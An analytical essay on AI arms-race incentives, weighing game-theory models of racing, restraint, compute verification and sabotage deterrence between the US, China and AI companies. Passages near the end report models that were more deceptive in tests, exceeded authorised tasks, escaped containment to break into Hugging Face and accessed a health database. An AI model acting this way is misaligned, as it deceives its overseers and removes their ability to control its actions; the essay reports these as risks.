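In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent targets are mostly about use. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Abraham and colleagues see some evidence that the United States concentrates more on developing the most advanced models and China more on spreading them through the economy. A country with China's priorities has less to lose by getting a new model a few months late.

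Chinese spending on AI is much lower than American spending, but the state funds a larger share of it. In mid-2025 Bank of America estimated that AI capital spending in China would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with the government providing more than half. Four American companies alone spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. The gap doesn't prove that China is unwilling to race, because export controls limit how many advanced chips its companies can buy, construction is cheaper there, and a developer that can catch up partly by copying needs to spend less.

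Military budgets show even less sign of a spending race. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. With defence spending at about $1 trillion, that would be around $10 billion. The Trump administration has requested $16.1 billion for a single class of nuclear missile submarine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. Mehuron's *Strategic Arsenal on the Decline* reports that long-range nuclear forces took 11 percent of the Pentagon's budget in 1984 and still took about 3 percent in 1995.

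Scharre calls the military contest between the United States and China a competition in adoption. He thinks having a technology first, or having the best version, matters less than working out how to use it, as armies had to do with tanks and aircraft. This fits Fearon's point that armed forces need time to turn an invention into a working capability. It also makes a rival's lead in research less alarming.

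But the incentive to race can be strong even when the budget share is small, because software is cheap compared with submarines. Scharre gives the example of Ukraine, which spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. He also fears a race in speed. If one side's machines choose targets faster than people can, the other side may feel forced to take its own people out of the decision, even if it distrusts the machines. This resembles the nuclear competition over who fires first, which never depended much on annual spending either.

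The Bennett School, a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, objects to treating AI as a contest between states. It compares AI to electricity and telecommunications, which made many countries richer regardless of who invented them. The leading companies do compete for market share, where one firm's gain is close to another's loss, but the school considers it misleading to view whole nations the same way. For example, if American AI helps a Chinese hospital treat its patients, neither country is worse off.

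Gains that spread in this way raise *B*, the value of coming second, and so soften the rivalry between countries. Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that commerce could also soften rivalry between companies. A firm might accept common standards that separate military from civilian AI to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of a profitable market.

But trade also gives states leverage. The Bennett School itself accuses the United States of using its control of key infrastructure to punish countries that do not comply. A government that has seen an ally lose access to American technology may want its own AI industry even if buying from abroad would make the country richer. The shared gains also do little for the companies, which make most of the decisions about pace. New medicines benefit even the country that comes second in AI, but a company in second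 place may not get the customers it needs to pay for its data centres.

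## How danger to the racer itself changes the incentive

A nuclear warhead in storage mainly threatens people in other countries, but it also carries some danger for its owner. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly gave false alarms of attack. President Eisenhower also authorised commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, although he knew this made an unintended war more likely. But a country that already owned thousands of warheads added little to these dangers by building another.

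AI developers have more reason to fear their own product than builders of nuclear weapons do. *Loss of control* means that an AI acts in ways its makers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. It could hurt the company or country that built the AI as badly as it hurts any rival. In 2019, Rohin Shah expected both sides of a race to take some care for this reason, since extinction is worse than losing. Game theorists disagree about whether this danger would slow anybody down.

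### Why a shared disaster might deter nobody

David Tan, a finance researcher, argues that it would not. His *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he wrote in 2025 and revised in May 2026, describes two countries that are both close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the other country, the follower, gets a share *S*. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are

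$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A country would rather lead than follow when *L* is greater than *F*. The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and leading is better when

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

The size of the disaster has dropped out. It comes back if the country asks whether deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys, which is worth zero. That requires *L* to be positive, or

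$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

Suppose *I* is 1, *S* is 0, π is 0.5 and *D* is 10. The countries start racing to deploy once the prize exceeds 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, but deployment is worth the danger only if the prize exceeds (1 + 5) ÷ 0.5, or 12. The range between 2 and 12 is the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute article described in words. If the prize is 6, the leader can expect 3 − 5 − 1, or −3, and the follower −5. Each country hurries to deploy because the leader's expected loss is 3 instead of 5, even though both would lose nothing if neither deployed.

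If *D* rises to 100, countries still start racing at a prize of 2, but deployment is worth the danger only if the prize is above 102. A bigger disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which countries race even though deployment brings an expected loss.

Danger can also strengthen the race incentive, even as it makes the technology less attractive. With a prize of 6 and no rival, deploying is worth 3 less than waiting, so the country waits. With a rival that is about to deploy, deploying is worth 2 more than waiting. The rival adds 5 to the value of hurrying, which is exactly the expected loss from the disaster, and it would add 50 if *D* were 100.

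A country's confidence in its own safety work makes this worse. Suppose a country thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.5 but its rival's only with probability 0.4. Waiting now means accepting a more dangerous AI, and the extra ten percentage points of risk lower the country's expected payoff by 1 when *D* is 10. That cancels the loss from deploying, so the country would rather go first for any prize above zero. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with *D*. The people who worry most about a disaster can then have the strongest reason to race if they also think they are more careful than everyone else, and two rivals can easily both think so.

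Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because it would only raise people's estimates of *D*. This seems too strong even within his own model. Developers would probably also learn from a disaster that their AI is less safe than they thought, which would lower π, and π does not cancel as *D* does. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the prize needed to start the race would rise from 2 to 10.

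The share *S* also matters a great deal. Tan sets it near zero because he expects the first country with AGI to dominate the second completely. If the follower instead gets 40 percent of the prize, the race starts at 10 and deployment is worth the danger above 20. Evidence that followers trail by only months, and Fearon's argument that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence, both suggest that second place is worth something.

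### What the nuclear comparison compares

Tan contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff. Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can retaliate, *V* is the gain from winning, and *D* is the damage from retaliation. A country that does not strike survives and gets zero. Striking is therefore better than waiting when

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 12. It rises to 102 when *D* is 100, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan concludes that fear of catastrophe restrains nuclear powers but not countries racing to AGI.

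The nuclear threshold equals the upper AI threshold because the two formulas are the same when *S* is zero, and in both, waiting is worth zero. The race to deploy AI starts at 2 only because Tan assumes there that waiting exposes a country to its rival's disaster. Waiting can also be dangerous for a nuclear power. If a leader in a crisis is sure that the enemy is about to launch, and expects to lose 5 by waiting, the same as the expected damage from retaliation after a first strike, the threshold for striking falls to 2. Tan is contrasting rivals that will hold back with rivals that will not, and either kind can occur with either technology.

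He also compares launching nuclear weapons with deploying AI, but most of the nuclear arms race consisted of building them. A country that decided in 1950 not to build a hydrogen bomb would still have faced the danger of nuclear war, because the Soviet Union could build one anyway. Danger did little to restrain the build-up because a country's own danger changed little whether or not it built one more warhead.

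If loss of control is a serious possibility, training or deploying a very capable AI might itself cause a catastrophe. This gives developers a possible reason for restraint that countries building nuclear arsenals mostly lacked. Holding back removes one possible source of catastrophe, but helps only if nobody else goes ahead. The reason for restraint is therefore weaker than the one against starting a nuclear war, since a country that did not attack could usually expect to survive, at least in the short term.

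### When mutual restraint is stable

Critics of the case for racing start from a rival that might hold back. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe AI, |*D*| the cost of doom, and *p* the chance that whoever builds the AI causes doom. If nobody builds it, nothing changes and everyone gets zero. A country that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|. Holding back is better when this is negative, which means when *p*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or

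$$p > \frac{W}{W + |D|}$$

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold for the chance of doom is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Above the threshold, neither country gains by breaking a mutual halt, so the contest is a stag hunt. The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula because neither country loses while both halt.

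If the rival does build, the chance of doom is *p* whether or not the country builds too, so doom cancels just as it does in Tan's model. The two arguments agree about both situations, and they reach opposite conclusions because each concentrates on a different one. With Tan's numbers, a prize of 6, and an even chance of going first if both countries try to deploy, the expected payoffs to one country are:

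| | Rival waits | Rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −5 |
| Country tries to deploy | −3 | −4 |

Tan studies the right-hand column, where waiting reduces the payoff by an extra 1. The doom threshold comes from the left-hand column, where deploying reduces the payoff by 3. Tan defends his choice by saying that Abraham and colleagues model the decision before a race begins, whereas he models the end of a race in which the rival is already accelerating.

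A real government would seldom be certain what its rival will do. With these payoffs, it should wait if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that its rival will wait too. If *D* is 100 instead of 10, deploying alone leaves it 48 worse off than waiting would, while waiting alone still leaves it only 1 worse off than deploying would, so a chance of about 2 percent is enough. A larger disaster therefore favours restraint when there is real doubt about what the rival will do. Tan's result that the size of the disaster is irrelevant holds exactly only when the rival is certain to deploy.

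The doom threshold depends on an assumed ratio of nine to one, and leaders may see the stakes differently. A company head who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing in time to save them could value winning almost as much as they fear doom, which would put the threshold near 50 percent. The calculation also treats a world without the AI as worth zero to everyone, although companies earn money from every improvement along the way.

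Some AI leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements don't commit executives to anything, and a company that wanted to keep racing might make them too.

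### How a leader can lower the danger

In Tan's model, a rival can deploy the moment a country hesitates. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Danger appears when the more advanced AI system gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. In this model, a leader that slows down therefore reduces the danger until its rival catches up.

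In one example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when its own AI advances at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival's does. Safety advances at half the full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1), or 0.5. Firms can sustain mutual restraint if the danger, measured as a rate over the same unit of time, is above 0.5, but not if it is below 0.5, because the extra growth is then worth the risk.

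Racing remains possible until the danger reaches (1 − 0.5) × 2, or 1. Past that point, a leader does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never slows down. At a danger of 0.9, the leader in the example gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so slowing down leaves it only about 1.5 percent worse off.

In this model, enough danger can end permanent racing. The result depends on the leader having some time before its rival catches up, so it applies better to a firm that is many months ahead than to one whose competitor has an equally capable model ready for release.

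Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, explains how a commercial prize can outweigh a strong fear of disaster. Gan considers three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any company ruins all three, and reaching that endpoint early improves a company's chance of commercial leadership. Gan takes the starting scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and warns that its numbers are not estimates.

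| What the companies do | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Choose separately, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow one common rule on pace | 69 months | 6% |

Fear for their own survival makes the companies very cautious once speed no longer affects who wins. While speed does affect who wins, each month saved is worth 0.25 percent to a company because it values earlier profits more, and another 2.5 percent because it becomes more likely to win. The company will accept a month's delay only if that lowers the danger from its own AI by at least 2.75 points. Gan adds up the danger month by month, so these are not quite points of probability. Since each company accounts for a third of the total danger, the same delay at all three would have to remove 8.25 points. Under a common rule, the delay would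 be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25 points, because nobody's chance of winning changes if everyone slows down together.

The companies in the model race at this speed partly because Gan assumed they would finish in 18 months, then worked out how much going faster would have to improve their chances of winning for them to do so. The model is therefore weak evidence that real companies care that much about the prize. It is better evidence that a self-interested company could race hard today even if it feared a catastrophe and would slow down a great deal without the prize.

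### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of a crash programme expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument but reply that such an advantage would also make racing far more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast, before rivals could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. In the doom threshold, the assumption therefore raises |*D*| and *p* as well as *W*.

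They add two dangers that do not require a disobedient AI. One is the attack on data centres that Mueller also describes. The other is that success would give the few people in charge of the project a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, so an American programme meant to protect democracy from China could end it in the United States.

The argument works well against someone who believes in a decisive advantage, because it uses that person's own premise. It is stronger on how bad a loss of control would be than on how likely it is. The harm follows almost directly from the AI's power, but a very powerful AI might be controllable, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the odds. The argument also applies less to a company that wants more customers or a government that wants somewhat better weapons, because neither has assumed that AI will overpower the world.

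Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which racing still makes sense. The United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, so building looks less risky than waiting. The choice would reverse if the chance of a Chinese project fell below 10 percent, or if the United States believed that extinction was much worse than defeat.

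### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

American physicists faced a version of this choice while building the first atomic bomb. At meetings in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists went on worrying until the first test in July 1945. The mathematician Richard Hamming later recalled that, shortly before the test, a man had asked him to check the arithmetic. Hamming thought it was right but could not vouch for the formulas, because nobody could do experiments at such energies.

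Arthur Compton, the physicist who warned in 1942 that German bombs might fall on the United States the next year, later said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman, who quote the remark, call this an extreme position, and few people have ranked the two outcomes so plainly.

But a German bomb would have been just as likely to ignite the atmosphere as an American one. If Compton believed his own warning that Germany might be ahead, he had reason to expect an American halt to leave most of the danger in place, and to give Hitler the bomb if the atmosphere did not ignite. This case falls in the right-hand column of the table. A halt would have made much more sense to someone who knew that Germany had given up on a crash programme that June.

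The Trinity test is weak evidence that people in a race will gamble with the whole world. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so the physicists were no longer racing anyone to the bomb when they accepted whatever danger remained. They also had calculations, which turned out to be right, that made igniting the atmosphere look very unlikely. The test shows that a fear of destroying everything did not stop the project once the experts thought the chance was tiny. It is little evidence of what they would have done if they had thought the chance was 10 percent, and AI developers have no comparable calculation to tell them whether their own risk is tiny or closer to 10 percent.

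### Safer technology and bolder racers

The calculations about the atmosphere helped clear the way for the test. Safety research can likewise clear the way for using AI, and Stafford and colleagues find that in some conditions this leaves everyone in more danger. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. Each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can make. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Losing the race is less bad, by an amount that depends on how hostile the states are to each other.

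In one example with fairly low hostility, the harm from losing is set at 0.3, and one state starts ahead of the other. When each use of the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states use it at every stage. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can be content to wait. Above about 20 percent, the leader can also be content to wait, and both use a safer version if they draw level. Cutting the risk of each use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would take chances they had been avoiding. These figures describe the most careful behaviour that the model allows, so real states might be less careful.

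This effect ends once the technology is safe enough that both states already use the most powerful version, because further safety improvements can then only help. Stafford and colleagues find that this happens sooner when the states are more hostile. Bitter enemies will risk using a dangerous technology anyway, so they have less caution to lose when it becomes safer.

Gan finds a milder version of this effect among companies. If they learned 25 percent more from safety research each month and kept to their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the companies respond by moving computing power into making AI more capable, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tested, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. This is a reason to expect less from safety research than it seems to offer, but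 hardly a reason to stop doing it, since most of the benefit remains.

How careful a racer is also depends on its position. Stafford and colleagues find that a state which is well behind gives up, while one that is slightly behind a bitter enemy may cut corners because it sees no other way to win. If it catches up, it can become more careful again. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among human players. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to whether their opponent had just played safe. Because the players were not risking their lives or their country, the experiment is better evidence about rivalry than about the fear of catastrophe.

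### Companies that hold back their own models

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model over safety concerns.

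The decision shows that competition does not force a company to release everything it builds, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI feared a catastrophe. A model that misreports its own work is also a bad product, and the company would suffer much of the harm from releasing it, through lost customers, lawsuits and embarrassment. OpenAI had already been embarrassed that summer, when two of its models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another accessed an Australian health database.

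Tan's model helps to explain why a company might act on such costs while discounting a much larger shared one. Suppose that a failed AI costs its developer an extra amount *P* that the follower does not pay. This cost does not cancel, so with *S* at zero the race now starts at

$$V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)P}{\pi}$$

In the original example, a private cost of 2 raises the threshold from 2 to 4. A private cost of 20, twice *D*, would raise it to 22, the point at which deployment is worth the combined danger to both countries. Tan proposes creating such costs by making developers deposit money that they lose if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate. Companies already face some private costs, whereas nuclear planners who ordered more warheads faced nothing similar.

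OpenAI could also wait more easily because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company loses less by cancelling an upgrade when its current product is a few weeks old. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if it had been losing customers to a better model, which is when a race incentive would be strongest.

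The people who run these companies say they are worried too. Rai notes that earlier in September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. But it is easier to call on everyone to slow down than to slow down alone.

Withholding a model from the public also need not slow a company down, because the company can use it to write code and run experiments that speed up work on the next one. If the danger is that the AI escapes its makers' control, that danger exists inside the company too. A halt to training would be a better sign that danger was restraining the race. OpenAI did announce a temporary halt that September to training its top models on tasks that involve outside tools, after the models had already broken out.

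## Whether rivals can see each other's progress and agree to slow down

OpenAI's competitors had to take its temporary halt in September largely on trust, because outsiders can't easily tell what a company is training. A company that suspects its rival is still working has a reason to keep working too. Verification, which means outside checks on whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, is supposed to remove that reason. But better information can make a race worse, since a company may learn that its rival is closer than it thought.

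### When knowing more makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that are racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Chance gives each state a capability *x* between 0 and some maximum. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so a state performs at *x* − *s*, and state *i* beats state *j* with probability

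$$P = \frac{e^{m(x_i - s_i)}}{e^{m(x_i - s_i)} + e^{m(x_j - s_j)}}$$

The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how much a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each side has a 50 percent chance whatever its lead. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, so η is how much worse a safe win by the rival is than its own. The model covers cutting corners on safety but not speed itself. A state with no rival would choose full safety, though, so every cut is a response to the other state.

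The effect of information is easiest to see when *m* is so high that the better performer always wins. If both states know both capabilities, the leader's safety is the gap between them divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader's safety works out at *x*/(1 + η), again up to 1. With η at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, two invented pairs of states give these results:

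| Capabilities | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 and 0.63 | 62% | 90% |
| 1.20 and 0.30 | 37% | 0% |

When states discover that they are nearly level, they cut almost all their safety work to get ahead, but if they discover that they are far apart, the leader is under less pressure to do so.

When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and knowing that the rival is close does less harm. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulated example, open information is more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. They think decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans knew enough to forecast fairly well when their bombs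 would be ready.

Historical examples show that knowing about a rival's progress can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to race. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme before October 1957. The Soviet Union then launched Sputnik publicly, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, launched its own satellite about four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, though it is not obvious which of its neighbours could have joined one. These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety, because a satellite launch endangered very few people.

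The leading American AI companies have made similar progress, and they spend as if more computing power will reliably produce better models. If they are right, *m* is high and publishing exact progress could make them less careful. But in this model the states cannot make agreements. A company that offers to stop if its competitor stops must be able to see whether the competitor has stopped, so an agreement to end the race may require the same information that could make companies less careful without one.

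### How governments check nuclear limits

The superpowers first monitored the weapons they could see without each other's permission. American satellites began photographing Soviet missile sites in 1960, which helped show that the missile gap was imaginary. A silo takes months to dig and is hard to hide, so analysts could use satellite photographs to count silos, bombers on airfields and submarines under construction. In 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to conceal their forces from them.

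A photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are on the missile, and a warhead is small enough to fit in a van. Early agreements therefore limited launchers. START I later assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, such as ten for the largest Soviet one, and counted every missile of that type as carrying that number. New START let inspectors choose a missile and count the warheads on it, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It counted each bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry, and neither treaty limited warheads in storage.

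Seismic stations can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Stations have improved since then, but a large cavity can still muffle a small explosion. Stations also cannot detect an untested bomb, and South Africa's programme never produced a confirmed test.

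Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the uranium and plutonium that a country declares. They visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at a complex they were inspecting. The agency only learned how large the programme was after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Rough verification was enough for the superpowers because a few extra warheads add little. A country that hides 50 warheads from a rival with 1,550 gains almost nothing. Verification in Iraq had to be stricter because going from no bombs to one would have changed a great deal. How strict verification must be for AI therefore depends on whether a hidden project could produce a large lead or only a slightly better product.

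### What outsiders can see of AI

Developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the data centres holding these chips are so large and give off so much heat that a country can't easily put them underground. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and grid operators know how much power the buildings draw. Very few companies can make the best chips, so a government could in principle track each chip from the factory to the building where it runs.

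The activity inside a data center is much harder to see. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of AI agents on secret research, and the building looks the same from above. A better training method may take up only a few pages of notes, and the finished weights fit on a handful of drives. Limits on training would also not cover a company that has finished training a model and is using it internally to design the next one.

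Better methods also wear away any limit on computing power. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every *T* months. A developer held to a fixed amount *C* can then do, after *t* months, what would originally have taken

$$E = C \times 2^{t/T}$$

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that *T* had been about eight months for language models. At that rate, a developer under a fixed limit could do after two years what once took eight times as much computing power, and a regulator who wanted to hold capability still would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level. Cheating would also get easier, because a secret project that would have needed 80,000 chips would need only 10,000, which could be hidden in a much smaller building. The limit itself would probably slow these efficiency gains, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Nuclear inspectors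 have no equivalent problem. For decades, the IAEA has used eight kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for one bomb.

### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and the technology is used across much of the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from merchant ships, so a government can count a rival's warships without going aboard. A civilian uranium plant can look much like a military one, but nuclear technology is used in only a small part of the economy and the armed forces. Governments could tolerate inspections because an inspector at a power station learns very little about the rest of the country's military or economy.

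Inspecting an AI system might require examining its algorithms, training data and planned uses, which could reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an "IAEA for AI" would fail even if relations between governments were good. They also expect AI to make ordinary weapons harder to identify. For example, an uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support, and an army could retrain a network of farm drones for reconnaissance in hours.

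They do think governments could make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets stood above ground, so observers could tell them apart by satellite. Similarly, the leading countries and companies could agree to run military AI on separate networks and special hardware. This would help with limits on weapons but do much less to slow the race to AGI, which companies are running with civilian models.

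Advocates of verifying compute use argue, reasonably, that inspectors could check a limit on pace without exposing secrets. The limit would apply to both military and civilian AI, so no one would have to separate them. Inspectors would need to know how much computing power went into a training run, which they could learn without reading the model. For example, a chip could record short fingerprints of the weights during training. The owner would later repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on a machine that both sides trust, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints match. If 2 percent of the records were false and inspectors checked 100 at random, they would have about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one false record.

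That calculation covers only the chips that a country declares, as the IAEA's measurements did in Iraq. Someone would still have to find undeclared data centres through satellites, power records and chip sales. The technology isn't ready either. Hendrycks and Khoja call work on checking chips' locations and inspecting data centres early but promising, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes speeding up such research so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. The same list recommends extending the American lead over China, partly to allow more time to manage the risks. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is persuasive against a treaty on military AI but weaker against a limit on very large training runs, as long as those runs need very large buildings.

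### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals that cannot verify each other's restraint might still deter each other. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. In their view, it would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, by attacking the data centre. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

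The RAND model of the race can be used to estimate how large the threat of sabotage would have to be to deter a country from accelerating alone. In the model's large-prize example, first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that accelerates alone gains 16 but loses 10 through shared danger. If sabotage has a probability *z* of reducing the winner's payoff to that of second place, the expected gap between first and second shrinks to (1 − *z*) × 80, and accelerating alone leaves the country worse off once *z* exceeds 37.5 percent.

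The threat of sabotage can also strengthen the incentive to accelerate if a fast country can finish before anyone stops it. Suppose sabotage succeeds half the time against a country at the baseline pace but only 10 percent of the time against one that accelerates. A country that accelerates when its rivals do not then raises its payoff from 40 to about 60. Without the threat, accelerating raised it only from 60 to 66.

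Mazarr's RAND paper, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious moment to strike. Each government would watch the other with near paranoia. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that the Cold War was stable because neither side could get away with a first strike, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both sides being ready to make one. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* also contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, saying that MAIM lacks a clear red line. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, further argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe.

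Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. David Abecassis had objected that this process might take only days or weeks, but they answer that most forecasts give it months or years, which would leave time to act. They also think deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has brought down the American power grid.

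Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger of a preventive attack comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had named it MAIM. Their answer on visibility is less convincing, because an attack on the power grid is obvious once it happens, while a company could cross the line they propose gradually, inside its own buildings. People already disagree about how much of the research at Anthropic and Google is done by AI, even though both companies publish reports on the subject.

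RAND also objects that a country loses its AI project whether it gives up voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating threats could still push a determined country towards less dangerous methods, or make it spend heavily on protection. They want governments to avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could take for a bid for dominance. They think deterrence could eventually lead to inspections, because each side would benefit from letting the other inspect its projects.

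### Making second place survivable

MAIM lowers *A*, the value of coming first. The strategy that Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* would in effect raise *B*, the value of coming second. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is for the country to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, not to win the race or slow it down. The idea draws on what made the nuclear rivalry more stable, when a secure force meant that falling behind was no longer fatal.

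In the same example, raising *B* from 20 to 50 cuts the gain from accelerating alone to 0.2 × 50, or 10, which just balances the danger. Any higher value of *B* makes mutual restraint stable. If Fearon is right that the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons would survive AGI, the great powers already have part of this protection.

A country can also start on AGI Rideout without knowing how far its rival has got, which helps when neither side can see inside the other's laboratories. A government needs a working backup for its power grid whether its rival is six months ahead or two years behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and suggests that a resilient country could reach advanced AI after its rival and still pull ahead later.

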